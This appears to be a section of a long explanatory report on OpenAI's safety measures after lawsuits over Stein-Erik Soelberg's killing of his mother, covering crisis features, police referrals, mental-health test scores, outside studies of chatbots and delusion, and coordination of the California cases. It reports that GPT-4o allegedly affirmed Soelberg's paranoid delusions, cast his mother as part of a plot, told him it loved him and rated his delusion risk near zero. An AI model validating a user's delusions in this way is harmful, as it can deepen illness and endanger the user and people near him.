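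OpenAI expanded access to local crisis lines and had ChatGPT suggest breaks during long sessions, but users decide whether to act on either. Neither change would likely have helped Soelberg much. According to the bank, he had come to see police officers and emergency technicians as enemies, so he had little reason to trust a stranger on a crisis line. A reminder might have interrupted a long session, but it would not have corrected the false statements he had just read.

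In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let a parent link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over. The parent can then limit how ChatGPT responds to the child and switch off features such as memory. If OpenAI's system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, the company may notify the parent, but the parent cannot read the chats. OpenAI later added age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18. Since August 2026, the company has placed suspected minors in a separate version of ChatGPT, as it announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*.

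None of these protections would have applied to Soelberg, but some address complaints by his estate or his mother's. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported that OpenAI had strengthened measures to prevent ChatGPT from expressing personal feelings towards teenagers. The bank alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg it loved him. The teen version also suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and lets parents set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. Adults have a weaker form of the first protection, since OpenAI's October 2025 training also taught the default model to encourage human contact when a user seems too attached to it.

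### Changes since the lawsuits

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. It first removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two days after police found the bodies. It then brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after they complained, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT they had set up for particular tasks, according to the company's help page, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

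OpenAI gave commercial reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help its fans had missed. That 0.1 percent could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, because OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users by late February. OpenAI made the announcement a month after the second lawsuit but mentioned neither the lawsuits nor safety.

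Both estates call GPT-4o defective, so removing it from ChatGPT is the most direct change to the product they are suing over. The removal would have protected someone like Soelberg only if the replacement behaved better. OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models instead of closing them, so a user deep in a delusional exchange could continue it with a different model. The company also kept GPT-4o in its API, which outside developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products, so people could still use GPT-4o outside ChatGPT.

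In May 2026, OpenAI launched the alert it had been considering since the previous August. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to get in touch first. Trained staff then review the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish this review within an hour. If the staff agree that the risk may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message to say that self-harm came up and suggest that they check in. The message contains no part of the chat.

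Soelberg would have had to sign up for this feature himself. Futurism, a technology news site, pointed out that some people, including those with delusional or dangerous ideas, may confide in a chatbot precisely because they don't want another person to know. Soelberg might also have named his mother as his contact and then removed her once he began to suspect her, as the feature allows. If he had named somebody else, his messages about being with ChatGPT "in another life" might have led to an alert, but his belief that his mother was poisoning him would not have, because the feature covers only self-harm. Even then, the alert would not have told the contact that Adams might be in danger.

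A week later OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which it explained in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model writes short factual notes about warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later chats because some requests look harmless without the context of an earlier conversation. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It trained ChatGPT to respond to such context by calming the conversation, withholding dangerous details or suggesting something safer.

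The summaries carry forward a reason for caution, whereas Lyons alleges that ChatGPT's memory carried forward Soelberg's delusion. If a summary had recorded that he believed his mother was trying to kill him, ChatGPT might have treated his next question about the printer differently. But OpenAI designed the summaries for acute risks of suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It did not say that a persecutory delusion would be enough to trigger one if the user showed no sign of wanting to hurt anybody.

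OpenAI announced its latest relevant changes on 30 October 2026, in a post listed in its *Safety* news as *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user seems fixated on violence. This applies to adults as well as teenagers, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). If a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will also be more careful with information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI expected to start introducing the new safeguards within a few weeks.

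It is hard to tell whether Soelberg's conversations would have qualified. They contained plenty of violence, but in the chats he published he was the intended victim. A system that looks for people who dwell on hurting others could miss someone who believes his life is in danger, even though he may attack in what he thinks is self-defence.

### When OpenAI contacts the police

By August 2025, OpenAI was willing to report an imminent threat to another person, but not a risk of self-harm. For users at risk of suicide, it has relied on supportive replies, crisis lines and, since May 2026, an optional alert to a trusted contact. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT tells the user to seek emergency help.

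When the danger is to somebody else, OpenAI may act without the user's agreement. *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes the steps. Automated systems scan conversations and user behaviour for possible violations of OpenAI's rules. Trained staff then review flagged conversations in context, including patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for closer investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

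A version of this process was already in place while Soelberg's chats were getting worse. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who, Canadian police allege, killed eight people the following February in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The company did not alert the police at the time, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February 2026, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained that staff had reviewed the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

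If that account did not meet the threshold, Soelberg's public chats almost certainly would not have met it either. OpenAI staff may never have looked at his conversations, because the review starts with an automated flag and the company has not said publicly whether its systems flagged his account.

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had since made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, and that it would refer the Canadian account if it discovered the account under the new rules. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for OpenAI to see a risk of imminent violence, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She said OpenAI had worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", which could be before or after the Connecticut estates sued. She also promised further steps in response to Tumbler Ridge, including direct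 contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who open new accounts. The suspect had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the suspect's name.

The newer criteria make a police referral more plausible in a case like Soelberg's. In his messages he had identified a particular person, whom he lived with and believed had tried to kill him. A psychiatrist who read the messages together might see danger in them even without a threat. But OpenAI still requires the risk to be imminent and credible, and a reviewer could reasonably conclude that Soelberg was a frightened man who needed a doctor. The reviewer would probably not know about his arrests or suicide attempts. The Greenwich police knew about them, so even a cautious referral might have meant more to them than to OpenAI.

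OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not say how many concerned threats to a particular person, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised safety reports every six months from early 2027, which may fill some of these gaps.

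One of the cases OpenAI cited also involved a possible family killing. A farmer in Brazil allegedly used ChatGPT for two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. According to Rijo, the authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The case suggests that a referral can reach the police before a family killing, though it is unclear whether one would have happened here. Soelberg, however, did not discuss plans to kill in his public chats, as the farmer allegedly did in his.

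Police can also ask OpenAI for user data. Under a policy in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI gives governments this data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that somebody faces death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Such requests help only if officers already suspect that a person's chats matter.

OpenAI treats suicide and violence separately, which leaves a gap for people like Soelberg. It may direct a user who talks about killing himself to a hotline and alert a friend, or ban a user who talks about killing someone else and report him to the police. But if an adult seems psychotic and shows no sign of suicide or violence, OpenAI's posts do not provide for a human to review his chats, so his protection depends on how the model replies.

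### What the estates want from ChatGPT

OpenAI has moved towards several of the safeguards that the estates' allegations call for, but each measure is narrower than the problem the estates describe.

| What the estates say ChatGPT lacked | OpenAI's closest change | What the change leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection of false premises (bank) | Training not to affirm ungrounded beliefs, October 2025 | The model cannot check claims about a user's private life |
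| Referral to mental health care (bank) | The same training, and wider access to hotlines | The user has to seek the help himself |
| Detection of patterns typical of paranoid psychosis (Lyons) | Training and routing, autumn 2025 | Delusions alone do not lead to human review |
| An end to conversations that put an identifiable person at risk (Lyons) | Ending chats that fixate on violence, announced October 2026 | A user who sees himself as the victim may not trigger it |

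If OpenAI had instructed GPT-4o to stay in conversations about imminent harm, as the bank alleges, the change announced in October 2026 reverses that instruction.

OpenAI could argue that its changes make a court order unnecessary. The bank can reply that the company made them voluntarily and could undo them, just as it restored GPT-4o in August 2025 because paying users wanted it back. When it announced the model's final withdrawal, OpenAI promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" and to give adults more freedom. Many users would welcome that, but someone like Soelberg might well find a chatbot preachy if it kept questioning his belief that his mother was trying to poison him.

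## Do the changes protect a user with delusions?

Newer versions of ChatGPT are probably less likely than GPT-4o to affirm a delusion. OpenAI's tests suggest this, as do the judgments of clinicians it recruited to compare replies. But the tests measure ChatGPT's replies, not their effect on the user, and outside researchers have mostly tested models that OpenAI has since replaced.

### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

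When OpenAI described its new mental-health training in October 2025, it said that replies falling short of its standards had become 65 percent less common in conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, 65 percent less common in those involving self-harm, and about 80 percent less common in those involving emotional reliance on the chatbot. The comparison was with the 15 August version of GPT-5, so these figures do not show how much safer ChatGPT had become than GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used.

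A smaller study by psychiatrists and psychologists gives a better idea of that. They judged replies in difficult mental-health conversations and found 39 percent fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, in a sample of 677. For self-harm and suicide the drop was 52 percent, in a sample of 630. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so it is unclear how often the new model still gives undesired replies. If half of GPT-4o's replies in the mental-health sample were undesired, about 30 percent of the new model's would be.

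The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time. If they had rated replies good or bad at random, they would have agreed half the time, so they did share a standard, but in roughly a quarter of cases one expert accepted a reply that another rejected. Experts might also disagree about some of Soelberg's chats, but probably few would defend the "clinical cognitive profile" that put his delusion risk near zero.

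In OpenAI's automated test of more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 27 percent of them and the October version in 92 percent. Another language model graded the replies, according to the addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (a document on a model's risks and test results). It checked only that a reply contained nothing OpenAI's policy forbids, so a reply can pass without doing much to help a frightened person.

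The starting score was also low partly because OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly. Those models were bound to score poorly, and a retrained one was likely to score better. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent normal use, so the August model's 73 percent failure rate on the test is not the share of deluded users it failed.

OpenAI also reported more than 95 percent reliability in long conversations, where the company had admitted that its safeguards could weaken. The published test used conversations in which people asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, which limits its relevance to Soelberg. Repeatedly refusing such requests is a fairly well-defined task. Soelberg brought new "evidence" to each conversation, and a model would have had to judge every piece of it.

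### How many users show signs of psychosis?

OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The signs appear in about 0.01 percent of messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives:

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week

City AM's *ChatGPT*, a newspaper article about the October changes, gives the same figure. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. At the same rate, that would be:

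1,200,000,000 × 0.0007 = 840,000 people a week

The second estimate assumes that the rate has stayed the same for a year while the number of users grew by half, and that OpenAI's 1.2 billion are all people who chat with ChatGPT as the 2025 users did. Either assumption could be wrong. OpenAI warned that its own estimate could change materially as its methods improved and its users' behaviour changed.

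Detection errors could matter even more. Because the condition is rare, a system that is right about almost everybody can still produce mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would be 600,000 of the 1.2 billion weekly users, and only 240,000 of the 840,000 would be real cases. The system will also miss people, so the true number would be higher than 240,000.

Even a small failure rate would affect many people. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply to 1 percent of the estimated 840,000 people, that would be 8,400 people in a week. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT made these people ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3 percent of people worldwide, so any product with a billion users will have many who are psychotic for unrelated reasons.

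### Scores for newer models

A month later, a new version of the everyday chat model, GPT-5.1 Instant, lost some of the October gains. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that it scored 88.3 percent on the automated mental-health test, down from 94.4 percent for the October model. OpenAI had rerun the test, so the October score differs slightly from the original 92 percent. Early measurements on live users suggested a slight improvement instead, but OpenAI had low confidence in that result because so few users get bad replies of this kind.

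On the same test, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored only 46.6 percent on mental health, about half the updated everyday model's score, although OpenAI had justified routing by citing its reasoning models' greater consistency. Its successor, GPT-5.1 Thinking, scored 68.4 percent. These scores mean that a deluded user's protection in late 2025 could depend heavily on which model answered. They do not prove that the router made anything worse, because OpenAI can route messages to other models it considers safer.

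This test is more relevant to the Connecticut deaths than its artificial selection of cases might suggest. OpenAI says the test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models. A user who had talked to GPT-4o for months and then continued the conversation with its replacement would be in much the same position, because the old model's endorsements would still be in the conversation.

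Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant in early 2026, OpenAI added a test in which a simulated user adapts to each of the model's replies and tries to draw it into a bad one. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported mental-health scores of 81.8 percent for GPT-5.1 Instant, 100 percent for both GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, and 99.9 percent for GPT-5.5 Instant.

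Two later documents cover more models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released in July, compares the reasoning models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, compares the models that most people were using in ChatGPT.

| Model | Mental health | Self-harm | OpenAI document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 90.4% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.5% | July 2026 |
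| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 97.7% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 86.8% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 85.6% | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 81.6% | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 83.9% | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | 99.1% | 96.7% | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 98.1% | 90.1% | August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 97.7% | 91.1% | August 2026 |

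Small differences in this table probably mean little, because the same model, GPT-5.3 Instant, scored 100 percent in the May document and 98.4 percent in the August one. That difference is larger than the one between most of the recent models.

The decline for GPT-5.5 is too large to dismiss like that. Its predecessor broke OpenAI's mental-health policy in 1.5 percent of messages, while GPT-5.5 did so in 18 percent, twelve times as often. In the July card, OpenAI did not explain the decline. GPT-5.6 Sol then reversed it. So a new model can undo much of an earlier safety gain, even when the company is measuring the problem and says it wants to fix it.

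Self-harm scores are less reassuring than the mental-health scores, and they matter to the Soelberg suit because it concerns his suicide. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1 percent, a statistically significant decline from the 96.7 percent scored by the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that tests on live users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. The company said it would look into why the two kinds of test gave different results.

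The 98.1 percent score is per message. If each reply had an independent 1.9 percent chance of breaking the rules, a conversation of 50 replies would have about a 62 percent chance of containing at least one that did. Real failures probably cluster, with one bad reply making the next more likely, so fewer conversations would go wrong, but those would go wrong more badly. The calculation is not a forecast for real users, because the test is much harder than ordinary use and OpenAI runs it without the product's other safeguards. It does show how a model with a high score per message could still fail in a relationship as long as Soelberg's.

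OpenAI has also tried to forecast how its models behave in real use. For the July card, it took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labels to find replies that broke its rules. It predicted that disallowed mental-health replies would fall from 0.03 percent of turns under GPT-5.5 to 0.02 percent, or about one in 5,000. This method has the advantage of using real conversations, though only from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. Because it replaces only the final reply, it cannot show how a conversation would have developed if the model had responded sensibly from the beginning.

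The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 prevalence estimate. Taken literally, the two figures would mean that ChatGPT gives more disallowed mental-health replies (0.02 percent of turns) than it receives messages showing signs of psychosis or mania (0.01 percent). Most likely, the figures count different things, or the labels include false alarms, which OpenAI acknowledges can happen with rare behaviour. In either case, multiplying the figures would not give a reliable estimate of how many people ChatGPT harms.

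OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI added to the card later that month, did about as well as their predecessors.

### What outside researchers have found

OpenAI writes the policies, trains the models to follow them, and tests whether they do. Independent tests would be a useful check, but outside researchers don't have OpenAI's record of real conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026), a paper on measuring delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots, notes that none of the six earlier efforts it discusses used real conversations between users and chatbots.

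*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) is an early attempt to test how chatbots respond to delusional users. Its researchers wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each, in which a user slides into a delusion and then towards harm. The delusions include being a messiah and being loved by the chatbot, and the harms include self-harm, isolation and financial ruin. The conversations come in pairs, with the dangerous idea stated openly in one and only implied in the other. The researchers ran them on eight models, which produced 1,536 replies.

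Each reply scored 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it went along with it and 2 if it amplified it. The average was 0.91, close to going along with the delusion. The models suggested help or otherwise intervened in about 37 percent of the turns that called for it, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. The models did worse when the user only implied the danger. A man who asks a chatbot to scan a restaurant receipt for hidden messages is closer to implying danger than to announcing a plan.

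The study came out in September 2025, just before OpenAI's October update, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. It is therefore good evidence about the generation of chatbots Soelberg used, but not about what ChatGPT does now. The same limits apply to a test by a developer named Paech, which scored simulated conversations on nine kinds of behaviour. According to *DelusionEval*, every model Paech tested reinforced delusions.

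*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, published in April 2026, examined two chatbots in 20-turn conversations. In one example, ChatGPT-5 repeatedly urged a simulated user to seek help. The user eventually agreed to call the 988 crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and later at the hospital, apparently while still typing. ChatGPT responded positively throughout. It was right to urge the user to get help, but it took each new claim at face value and had no way to do otherwise. This was not a terrible mistake, since real patients do use their phones in ambulances.

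The researchers acknowledge that many people go through far more than 20 turns in one sitting. They want to know whether a chatbot still recommends help as firmly at the end of a day's use, when a person who has been ruminating for hours may be tired and vulnerable. Neither their test nor OpenAI's published scores measure this.

Simulated users are the obvious weak point in these studies, and some researchers have tried to make them more credible. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two of its authors, both with doctoral training in clinical psychology, rated how distressed and how detached from reality a sample of the simulated messages seemed, then compared their ratings with what the simulation was meant to produce. This tests whether a message meant to sound delusional does sound that way to a clinician, but not whether a real person would have sent it at that point in the conversation.

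*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) comes closest to Soelberg's case. It pairs psychiatric conditions with things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance that it is fine to skip therapy. In one pairing, a simulated user with paranoid experiences suspects that someone is monitoring, targeting or signalling to them, and wants the chatbot to validate the belief. Soelberg's chats about the blinking printer fit this pattern almost exactly. A developer could have written a test like this in 2024 without knowing anything about him, and it could have caught the problem before release.

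All of these studies except *DelusionEval* appeared before GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, so they cannot be used to check OpenAI's scores for its newest models. Such gaps are hard to avoid because OpenAI replaces its models every few months, and researchers take about as long to test one and write up the results.

Small tests can also miss rare failures. A model that gives no dangerous replies in 300 conversations could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 1 percent. That rate would be excellent in a research paper, but at ChatGPT's scale it would be a serious problem for thousands of people. OpenAI could run far larger tests than anyone else, and the most useful thing it could publish might be absolute failure rates for conversations like Soelberg's, checked by clinicians it does not pay.

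### Would better replies have prevented the deaths?

Better replies might have made Soelberg less certain of his beliefs, or at least not added to them. The second seems more likely, because a model can leave out invented evidence without having to persuade the user of anything.

Changing Soelberg's mind would have been much harder. He had already dropped a friend who doubted him, and if ChatGPT had begun to question his beliefs, he might have switched to a competitor's chatbot that did not. His leaving would not have lowered OpenAI's scores.

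A safer reply also depends on the model detecting that something is wrong. Even with its safety summaries, OpenAI calls it "a difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise risk that becomes clear only over time, because the signs can be subtle or buried in ordinary conversation.

None of the studies above followed real patients to see whether a safer chatbot led to fewer hospital admissions, attacks or suicides. Such a study would be very difficult, because murder-suicides are so rare that even a large effect would be almost impossible to detect in national statistics, and researchers could not ethically assign psychotic people to a chatbot that flatters them. Hospital admissions for psychosis are more common, so comparing heavy and light users before and after a change of model might show an effect. That comparison would need to combine OpenAI's usage records with hospitals' diagnoses.

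### Reinforcing a delusion and causing one

The tests provide fairly strong evidence that chatbots, at least the 2025 models, often wrote replies that agreed with delusions or built on them. Soelberg's videos show GPT-4o doing this with a real person. The benchmarks cannot show whether such replies make people more deluded, because their users have no beliefs to change.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) used people's Reddit histories to build simulated users and measured how much delusion-related language appeared as they talked to a chatbot. The paper makes no clinical claims and notes that its score does not measure how intensely anyone holds a belief. It describes the conversations as stress tests that can indicate a risk, and the other simulations seem best read the same way.

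Clinical reports, by contrast, involve real patients but usually have no comparison group. For example, Keith Sakata, the psychiatrist who reviewed Soelberg's chats, had 12 hospitalised patients whom chatbots may have made ill. But some of them may have used AI heavily because they were already becoming ill. People who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly, withdraw from others and search for meaning in odd places, all of which can draw them to a chatbot that is available at any hour. A dozen cases from one psychiatrist are not enough to separate the two explanations, and both could be true of the same patient.

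The evidence that a chatbot can produce psychosis in a healthy person is thin. It is easier to believe that a chatbot can prolong or worsen an existing illness, because psychiatrists have long worried about relatives who go along with a patient's delusions, and a chatbot can do so all day. Soelberg's case fits this second claim better, since he was ill years before he used ChatGPT.

A chatbot could also change what a delusion is about without making the illness more severe. The benchmarks mostly score whether a model agrees and do little to test for this possibility, but it may be the most important one for the Adams suit. In the published chats, ChatGPT repeatedly treated Soelberg's mother as part of the plot. He was paranoid and lived with her, so he might have come to suspect her anyway. But even if he would have been just as ill without GPT-4o, he might have feared somebody else.

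## How did the Adams suit join the coordinated California cases, and where does it stand?

A San Francisco judge added the Adams suit to a group of California cases against OpenAI in February 2026, although Adams's estate objected. The group has since grown from 12 suits to 33. There is no public report of a ruling on the bank's claims, a trial date or a settlement.

### How coordination works in California

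When many people sue a company over the same product, their cases can start in different counties under different judges. Those judges might rule differently on the same claim, and each plaintiff's lawyers might question the same employees separately. To avoid this, California lets one judge take over related cases from all its counties.

Coordination has two stages, usually with a different judge for each. Someone involved in the cases petitions the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, and the council assigns a coordination motion judge. That judge decides whether the cases belong together and, if so, recommends a county. The council then arranges for a coordination trial judge to run the cases. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Case Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) Log* tracks these steps and lists the ChatGPT cases under number 5431. Later suits can join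 as "add-on" cases. Only cases in California state courts are eligible, so the federal Soelberg suit could not join.

A state statute requires the motion judge to weigh mainly whether the cases share an important issue of fact or law. The judge also considers how far each case has progressed, the courts' resources and calendars, the risk of conflicting rulings, whether the cases would likely settle without coordination, and the convenience of the parties, witnesses and lawyers.

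A coordination trial judge can answer a shared legal question once for every case in the group, while a judge with a single case can bind only the parties to it. The coordination judge can also appoint a few plaintiffs' lawyers to speak for the rest, have a witness testify once for use in all the cases, and choose which cases go to trial first.

A much larger group of cases in Los Angeles shows how coordination works. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), the plaintiffs put their common allegations into a master complaint, and individual plaintiffs filed short forms with their own details. Judge Carolyn Kuhl could then rule on a single demurrer, the defendants' argument that the complaints stated no valid claim even if the facts they alleged were true. Her ruling covered the master complaint and three of the short forms. She has also scheduled "bellwether" trials,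 which help both sides estimate what the other cases are worth. The next round, on 16 March 2027, involves three of nearly 3,000 cases, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge sets two new social media addiction trials for 2027*.

Each plaintiff in the coordinated ChatGPT cases keeps a separate case with its own evidence and damages, though some coverage calls the cases "consolidated", including a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). If the coordination judge decided that ChatGPT counts as a product, for example, the bank could rely on that ruling but would still have to prove that the chats led Soelberg to kill his mother.

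### Who wanted coordination, and why

On 6 November 2025, two organisations that sue technology companies, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven suits against OpenAI in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four were over suicides, and three were for living users who said ChatGPT had made them delusional. Eight days later, the plaintiffs in all seven asked for their cases to be coordinated with an eighth, the Raine family's, which Edelson PC was handling. The Tech Justice Law Project had helped prepare that case but no longer worked on it.

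Edelson's firm filed the Adams suit on 11 December 2025, the month in which the Judicial Council assigned a motion judge (Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons, 2026, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). Three weeks later, on 2 January 2026, the court received notice that the suit was a potential add-on to the coordinated cases. The judge's order does not identify who gave the notice, but it was probably not the bank, which opposed coordination.

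The petitioners gave their reasons for coordination in a memorandum, which is now public along with the Superior Court of California's order. They wrote that all eight cases concerned GPT-4o, that all the harm had occurred in or after April 2025, and that the defendants were essentially the same and would probably raise the same defences. They estimated that preparing the cases for trial would require terabytes of electronic records and testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. They expected OpenAI to file a similar demurrer in every case, and warned that separate judges would almost inevitably issue conflicting rulings.

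They also argued that the timing was right because OpenAI had not yet answered any of the complaints and nobody had begun discovery. They said coordination could also help the cases settle, since judges in coordinated proceedings push the parties to organise mediation.

The Volokh Conspiracy warned readers that the memorandum is partisan, but the memorandum's two main precedents are strong. In *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), a judge refused to coordinate about 600 breast-implant suits because the implants, warnings, defendants and injuries varied too much. An appeals court reversed his decision, holding that preparing the cases together would still be better. In *Ford Motor Warranty Cases* (2017), a judge refused to add 460 suits over allegedly defective vehicles to an existing group because each vehicle had its own repair history. An appeals court reversed that decision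 too.

The petitioners' arguments fit the Adams suit less well than the other cases. They described their clients as consumers injured or killed through their own use of ChatGPT, but Adams never used it. The bank is also suing Microsoft, which none of the eight original suits named. After *McGhan*, though, neither difference was likely to keep the Adams suit out. Some of the implant suits in that case also named doctors as defendants, and the appeals court said that anyone with unusual concerns could take them to the coordination judge, who could split off a case that was truly different.

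Four OpenAI companies and Altman filed a brief supporting the petition. The judge recorded no position from Microsoft and did not describe the reasons OpenAI and Altman gave. OpenAI had obvious reasons to support the petition, since it could defend itself before one judge and its employees would not have to testify repeatedly. But a single bad ruling could hurt the company in every case at once.

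First County Bank and Matthew Raine opposed the petition. The judge did not describe their reasons either. Edelson's firm represents both, which explains why the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) mentioned objections from only one plaintiffs' lawyer.

Edelson probably worried about delay and losing control. The Raine case was more than two months older than the seven petitioners' cases, and OpenAI had responded to it by the time of the hearing, so the Raines had the most to lose from waiting. The Adams suit was newer and less advanced, so it had less to lose from delay. But its claims about a killing and about Microsoft could get less attention in a group of mostly suicide cases, especially if lawyers from other firms led the group.

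### The order of 3 February 2026

Judge Stephen Murphy heard the petition on 30 January and granted it, then issued a written order four days later. He found that the cases were "complex", a category for lawsuits that need unusually close management, and suitable for coordination. He did not discuss the statute's factors one by one or answer the opponents, so the order does not show how he weighed what was different about the Adams suit.

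Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and chose the First Appellate District, the state appeals court that covers the city, to review the coordination judge's decisions. The bank had already filed in San Francisco, so its case got a new judge in the same courthouse.

He also paused all the cases until a coordination trial judge took over. During the pause, nobody could bring a discovery motion or continue a challenge to a complaint. Parties already disputing whether one side had properly answered the other's requests for evidence had to keep trying in good faith to resolve the dispute themselves.

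During the delay, OpenAI and Microsoft could not ask a judge to dismiss the Adams suit, and the bank could not ask a judge to make OpenAI hand over Soelberg's full chat history. The delay probably hurt the bank more, because it needed evidence that OpenAI already had.

OpenAI had filed its own motion for a stay, which Murphy was due to hear on 19 February. The company got a pause without having to argue for one, and Murphy took the motion off the calendar as moot. His order does not describe the motion, but OpenAI had probably asked for a pause while the motion judge considered coordination, which California's rules allow.

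### How many cases are in the group?

The written order covers 12 cases: five from Los Angeles, five from San Francisco, and one each from San Diego and Alameda counties. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* names the same four counties. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) also counts 12 suits, but incorrectly describes them all as wrongful death cases.

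The Daily Journal counted 13 cases after the January hearing, and The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* implied the same number by saying the Adams suit had joined "a dozen other cases". The thirteenth is probably *Knowlton v. OpenAI*. The petitioners had listed it in a spreadsheet they emailed to the court before the hearing, but Murphy saw no sign that anyone had given proper notice of it, so he left it out and said the parties could raise it with the trial judge.

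*California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in March that the Judicial Council had agreed to coordinate an "initial batch" of 10 cases. The council may have dealt with two of Murphy's 12 cases separately. The Adams suit is unlikely to have dropped out at this point, since later coverage describes Microsoft as a defendant in the coordinated cases.

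| Date | Suits | What the number refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2026 | 13 | Cases Murphy coordinated at the hearing, as reported | Daily Journal |
| 3 February 2026 | 12 | Cases in his written order | Superior Court of California |
| 12 March 2026 | 10 | "Initial batch" at the Judicial Council | Mealey's |

### What has happened since the order

The coordination trial judge is Ethan P. Schulman of San Francisco Superior Court. His assignment date is not clear from public reports, but he was in charge by early August 2026. Murphy's pause was to last until a trial judge took over, so it could have lasted weeks or about six months. Schulman could also have set new limits on motions once he had the cases.

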